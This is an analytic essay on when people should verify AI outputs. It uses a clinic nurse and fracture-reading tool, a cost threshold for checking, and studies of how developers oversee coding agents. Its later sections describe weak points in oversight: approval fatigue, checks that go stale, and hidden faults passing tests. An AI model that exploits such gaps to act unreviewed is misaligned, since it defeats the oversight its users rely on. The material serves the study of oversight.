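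With L at 2,000 and a clear image, someone who accepts pragmatic encroachment may deny that the nurse knows the wrist is unbroken, while a purist may say that the nurse knows but should still check. Either way, the patient has a second X-ray. Purists can more simply explain the case of a researcher who looks at the same result only to compile statistics, because they need not say that the researcher knows something that the nurse, with the same evidence, does not. But Schmidt and Blatt's practical advice does not depend on which view is right. A certifier cannot sensibly call a tool reliable enough without considering what people will use it for.

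### Trust as reduced monitoring

The informed nurse who checks only blurred images monitors the tool on a fifth of patients. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) define trusting a system as relying on it with little or no monitoring, so trust decreases as monitoring increases. This definition is narrower than what we mean by trust in a colleague, but researchers can measure it by counting checks.

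Trust in this sense can be well or badly founded. In the ideal case, someone justifiably believes that a system is trustworthy, holds this belief because the system really is trustworthy, and monitors it less as a result. Ferrario and Loi illustrate the possibilities with four physicians, who could equally be nurses:

| | Monitors little | Monitors a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-founded belief that the tool is trustworthy** | A trained nurse who knows the tool's error patterns from long use | A careful nurse who finds the tool useful but thinks it needs supervision |
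| **No such belief** | An enthusiast who relies on colleagues' praise or an attractive screen | A newcomer who has never used the tool |

The trained nurse and the enthusiast behave alike, so nobody can tell from the number of checks whether trust is well founded. Because of the threshold, the right amount of monitoring also depends on the stakes. When L is 2,000, the trained nurse should check as much as the careful one does.

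Ferrario and Loi find it implausible that explanations foster a user's trust in AI, as is often claimed, because tests are better evidence that a tool is usually right and because studying an explanation before accepting an output is itself a form of monitoring. In one of their examples, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI system that is usually more accurate than doctors with the same experience. An explanation shows that the pixels that mattered most to the system are far from the mole, so the dermatologist rejects its diagnosis. The explanation is useful because the dermatologist does not trust the system completely.

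Developers also use explanations to find faults before they release a system. Ferrario and Loi argue that this gives users no separate reason to trust it, because users should rely on the improved system for its test results, however the developers achieved them.

Explanations may contribute more to the patient's trust, because the patient relies on the nurse and the tool together. If explanations help the nurse catch errors, the pair becomes more reliable. Patients therefore have more reason to trust the pair when the nurse does not fully trust the tool. Ferrario and Loi add that explainability can serve as a proxy for the reliability of such pairs, since little test data on them exists. This last step is weak, because they argued from general considerations and called for experiments, and most experiments on AI advice have not found that explanations make people and AI more accurate together.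 A patient would learn more by asking how many fractures the clinic's nurses miss when they use the tool.

### Error rates that nobody knows

To apply the threshold, the nurse needs an estimate of p, but may have no good basis for one if nobody has tested the chatbot on X-rays. The clinic can test it, and the number of test cases it needs depends on the threshold. If the chatbot makes no mistakes, the clinic needs 29 cases to be 95% confident that its accuracy is above 90%, 149 for an accuracy above 98%, and 598 for one above 99.5%. As a rule of thumb, the number is about three times L/c. These figures assume that the test X-rays resemble those of the clinic's patients.

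Until someone has done the tests, the nurse should check the answers. Each check also adds to the chatbot's record, a benefit that the formula leaves out. A nurse who checks the first 150 answers spends 1,500, but may be able to rely on similar answers afterwards if all 150 were right. If the developer replaces the model in the meantime, the nurse has to start again.

Sometimes the nurse cannot check the chatbot's answer, for instance in a remote clinic where the X-ray machine has broken down. The nurse then has to either rely on the chatbot or do something else, such as send the patient to a hospital. The nurse can at least estimate the harm an unnecessary journey would do, while the risk of relying on the chatbot could be almost anything.

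### Errors with a common cause

The formula also holds only if a check always catches the error. This is unlikely if the nurse checks the fracture tool against a second product trained on the same images, because both will probably miss many of the same fractures. If a check catches a share q of errors, it is worthwhile only when c < q × (1 − p) × L, so the threshold becomes 1 − c/(qL). If c is 10, L is 500 and the check catches half of the errors, the threshold falls from 98% to 96%.

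With the lower threshold, the nurse checks less often because checking achieves less, and more patients' fractures go unnoticed. The clinic would do better to find a check that fails for different reasons, such as pressing on the bone.

A common cause can also make many errors happen at once. Suppose the tool reads 100 X-rays a day for several clinics. If its errors are independent, it will misread about five a day. But it might instead read every X-ray correctly on 19 days out of 20 and misread all 100 on the other day because of a faulty update. Its average accuracy would be 95% in both cases, but 100 errors in a day could overwhelm the local hospital and so do more than 100 times as much harm as one error.

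However, such errors are easier to discover. A clinic that checks a random 5% of its X-rays will catch only about 5% of independent errors, but its first check after the faulty update will reveal the problem. Some random checks can therefore be worthwhile even when every output passes the threshold, because checking one patient's X-ray can protect later patients.

### Fairness and reasons whatever the odds

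A clinic that minimises its average loss may treat some patients unfairly. Suppose checking an adult's result costs 10, but checking a child's costs 40 because a frightened child needs two members of staff. With L at 500, the threshold is 98% for adults and 92% for children. The nurse would check an adult's result that was 97% likely to be right, but not a child's that was only 93% likely. Children would run a greater risk because they were harder to examine. The clinic could reasonably decide to give everyone the same protection and accept the extra cost.

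The clinic also estimates the loss, L, although the patient suffers most of it. A slightly stiff wrist may be a nuisance to one person but end a violinist's career. The nurse can take this into account only by asking, and patients can say what matters to them only if they know software is involved in the decision.

Some obligations to explain decisions do not depend on how accurate the system is. If a system for refusing welfare payments is right 99.9% of the time, a person it wrongly refuses still needs to know the reason in order to contest the decision. The agency cannot explain only the wrongful refusals, because it does not know which ones they are. Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation and the European rules on automated decisions therefore still apply to very accurate systems. Even Schmidt and Blatt doubt that reliability can replace explanation everywhere, and think that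 many sensitive uses might be unacceptable without explanation.

So the nurse may be right to rely on the tool's output even though the clinic still owes the patient an account of the decision. To give that account, the clinic has to keep the image, the output and a note of what the nurse did, no matter how accurate the tool is.

### Agents and checks that go out of date

All of these difficulties can arise together with AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks using other software. Suppose the nurse asks an agent to process a patient's visit by running the fracture tool, reading the medical record, writing a letter and booking any appointment. If the work takes 50 steps and each is independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 61% (0.99⁵⁰). A full review also takes much longer than checking one X-ray, so c is higher. And the agent may send the letter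 before anyone has reviewed it.

A check can also go out of date while the agent works. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, describe an agent that helps a user, Oma, renew her passport. The agent checks a draft of the application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The result of the check remains among the messages the agent works from, but it is evidence only about the old draft. If the agent relies on it to submit the new draft, that reliance is unjustified, even if the new draft has no mistakes.

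Alglave and Cousot set out the conditions a system must meet before it acts on such a message:

- The claim in the message has support in the accepted facts of the domain, in the system's sources and in the messages selected for this step, and nothing in any of them supports the opposite.
- The evidence is current, which means that no later event has invalidated it.
- The necessary people have given their authority, for example by confirming this version of the draft.
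- The rules permit the change that the action would make in the world.

A separate program, called a safeguard, can check these conditions before each step and block the step if any fails. Uncertainty about a condition does not justify taking the step.

The same problem could arise at the clinic if the nurse replaced a blurred X-ray with a clear one after the agent had recorded "no fracture detected". The agent would have to run the tool again before writing to the patient, because the chance p applies to one output about one image and may not be the same for the next.

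This approach gives precise conditions, but people still have to supply the facts and the policy, and specify which events make a check out of date. Alglave and Cousot's method does not verify these inputs. A safeguard that blocked every step would be useless, but it would still count as sound under their definition.

### How people supervise delegated work

In practice, people do much of the checking, and software developers have the most experience of it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the same company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They restricted what it could do, agreed a plan with it, divided the work into small parts they could test separately, and reviewed the result. If they asked the agent to fix a fault, they felt they had to review everything again in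 case it had changed something else.

Many of the users took shortcuts, judging the work by the agent's plan, by whether the code passed its tests, or by skimming it. Some trusted the agent when they knew too little to judge its work. One gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers, although two agents may share the same faults.

One experiment suggests that such checks can fail badly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden fault but passed the tests provided, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 attempts at these tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code as 4 or 5 out of 5.

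In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants tried to check the code beyond running the compulsory tests, but often their checks could not have revealed the fault. For example, one program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In 35 tasks, participants obtained evidence that could reveal the fault, but in five of those they failed to recognise it.

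Programming knowledge seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. But only seven participants were advanced programmers and six were beginners, and some faults were much harder to find than others. Participants also improved from 28% to 51% after seeing their results for the first three tasks, although their confidence hardly changed.

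A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task came straight after one with an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. Just six people were in the second situation, so this result is only suggestive.

Many agents ask for permission before certain steps, but this may give users less control than it seems to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who receive many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic has made an automatic mode the default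 on several of its plans and reports that this mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, though the company has a commercial interest in letting its agent work without interruption.

Users have been moving in the same direction. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Experienced users approved steps automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupted more. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that they did so especially when something seemed unusual. Supervising this way may be sensible when an agent's mistakes look unusual, but the hidden faults in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment looked normal.

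Less supervision during a task also means more work before and after it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that someone still has to set the agent's limits beforehand and verify the result afterwards. A short summary can hide the step that mattered, and the agent that did the work may also write the explanation and run the checks. A detailed record doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), focusing on the agent's steps gave people useful context but could also justify overreliance.

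*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) asks instead which of an agent's decisions are important enough for the user to verify. The threshold can help answer this if the nurse applies it to each step rather than to the whole task. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each 99% likely to be right, and checking a step costs 10. An error in any of 18 steps costs 20 to put right, but an error in either of the other two, reading the X-ray and sending the patient home, costs 2,000. Checking every step would cost 200, and checking none would cost 43.6 on average. Checking only the two important steps would cost 23.6 on average, including errors in the other 18.

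The nurse can do this without understanding the rest of the agent's work, but the clinic has to identify the important steps in advance and prevent the agent from taking them alone. It also has to make sure the agent cannot take an equally dangerous step that nobody thought to list.
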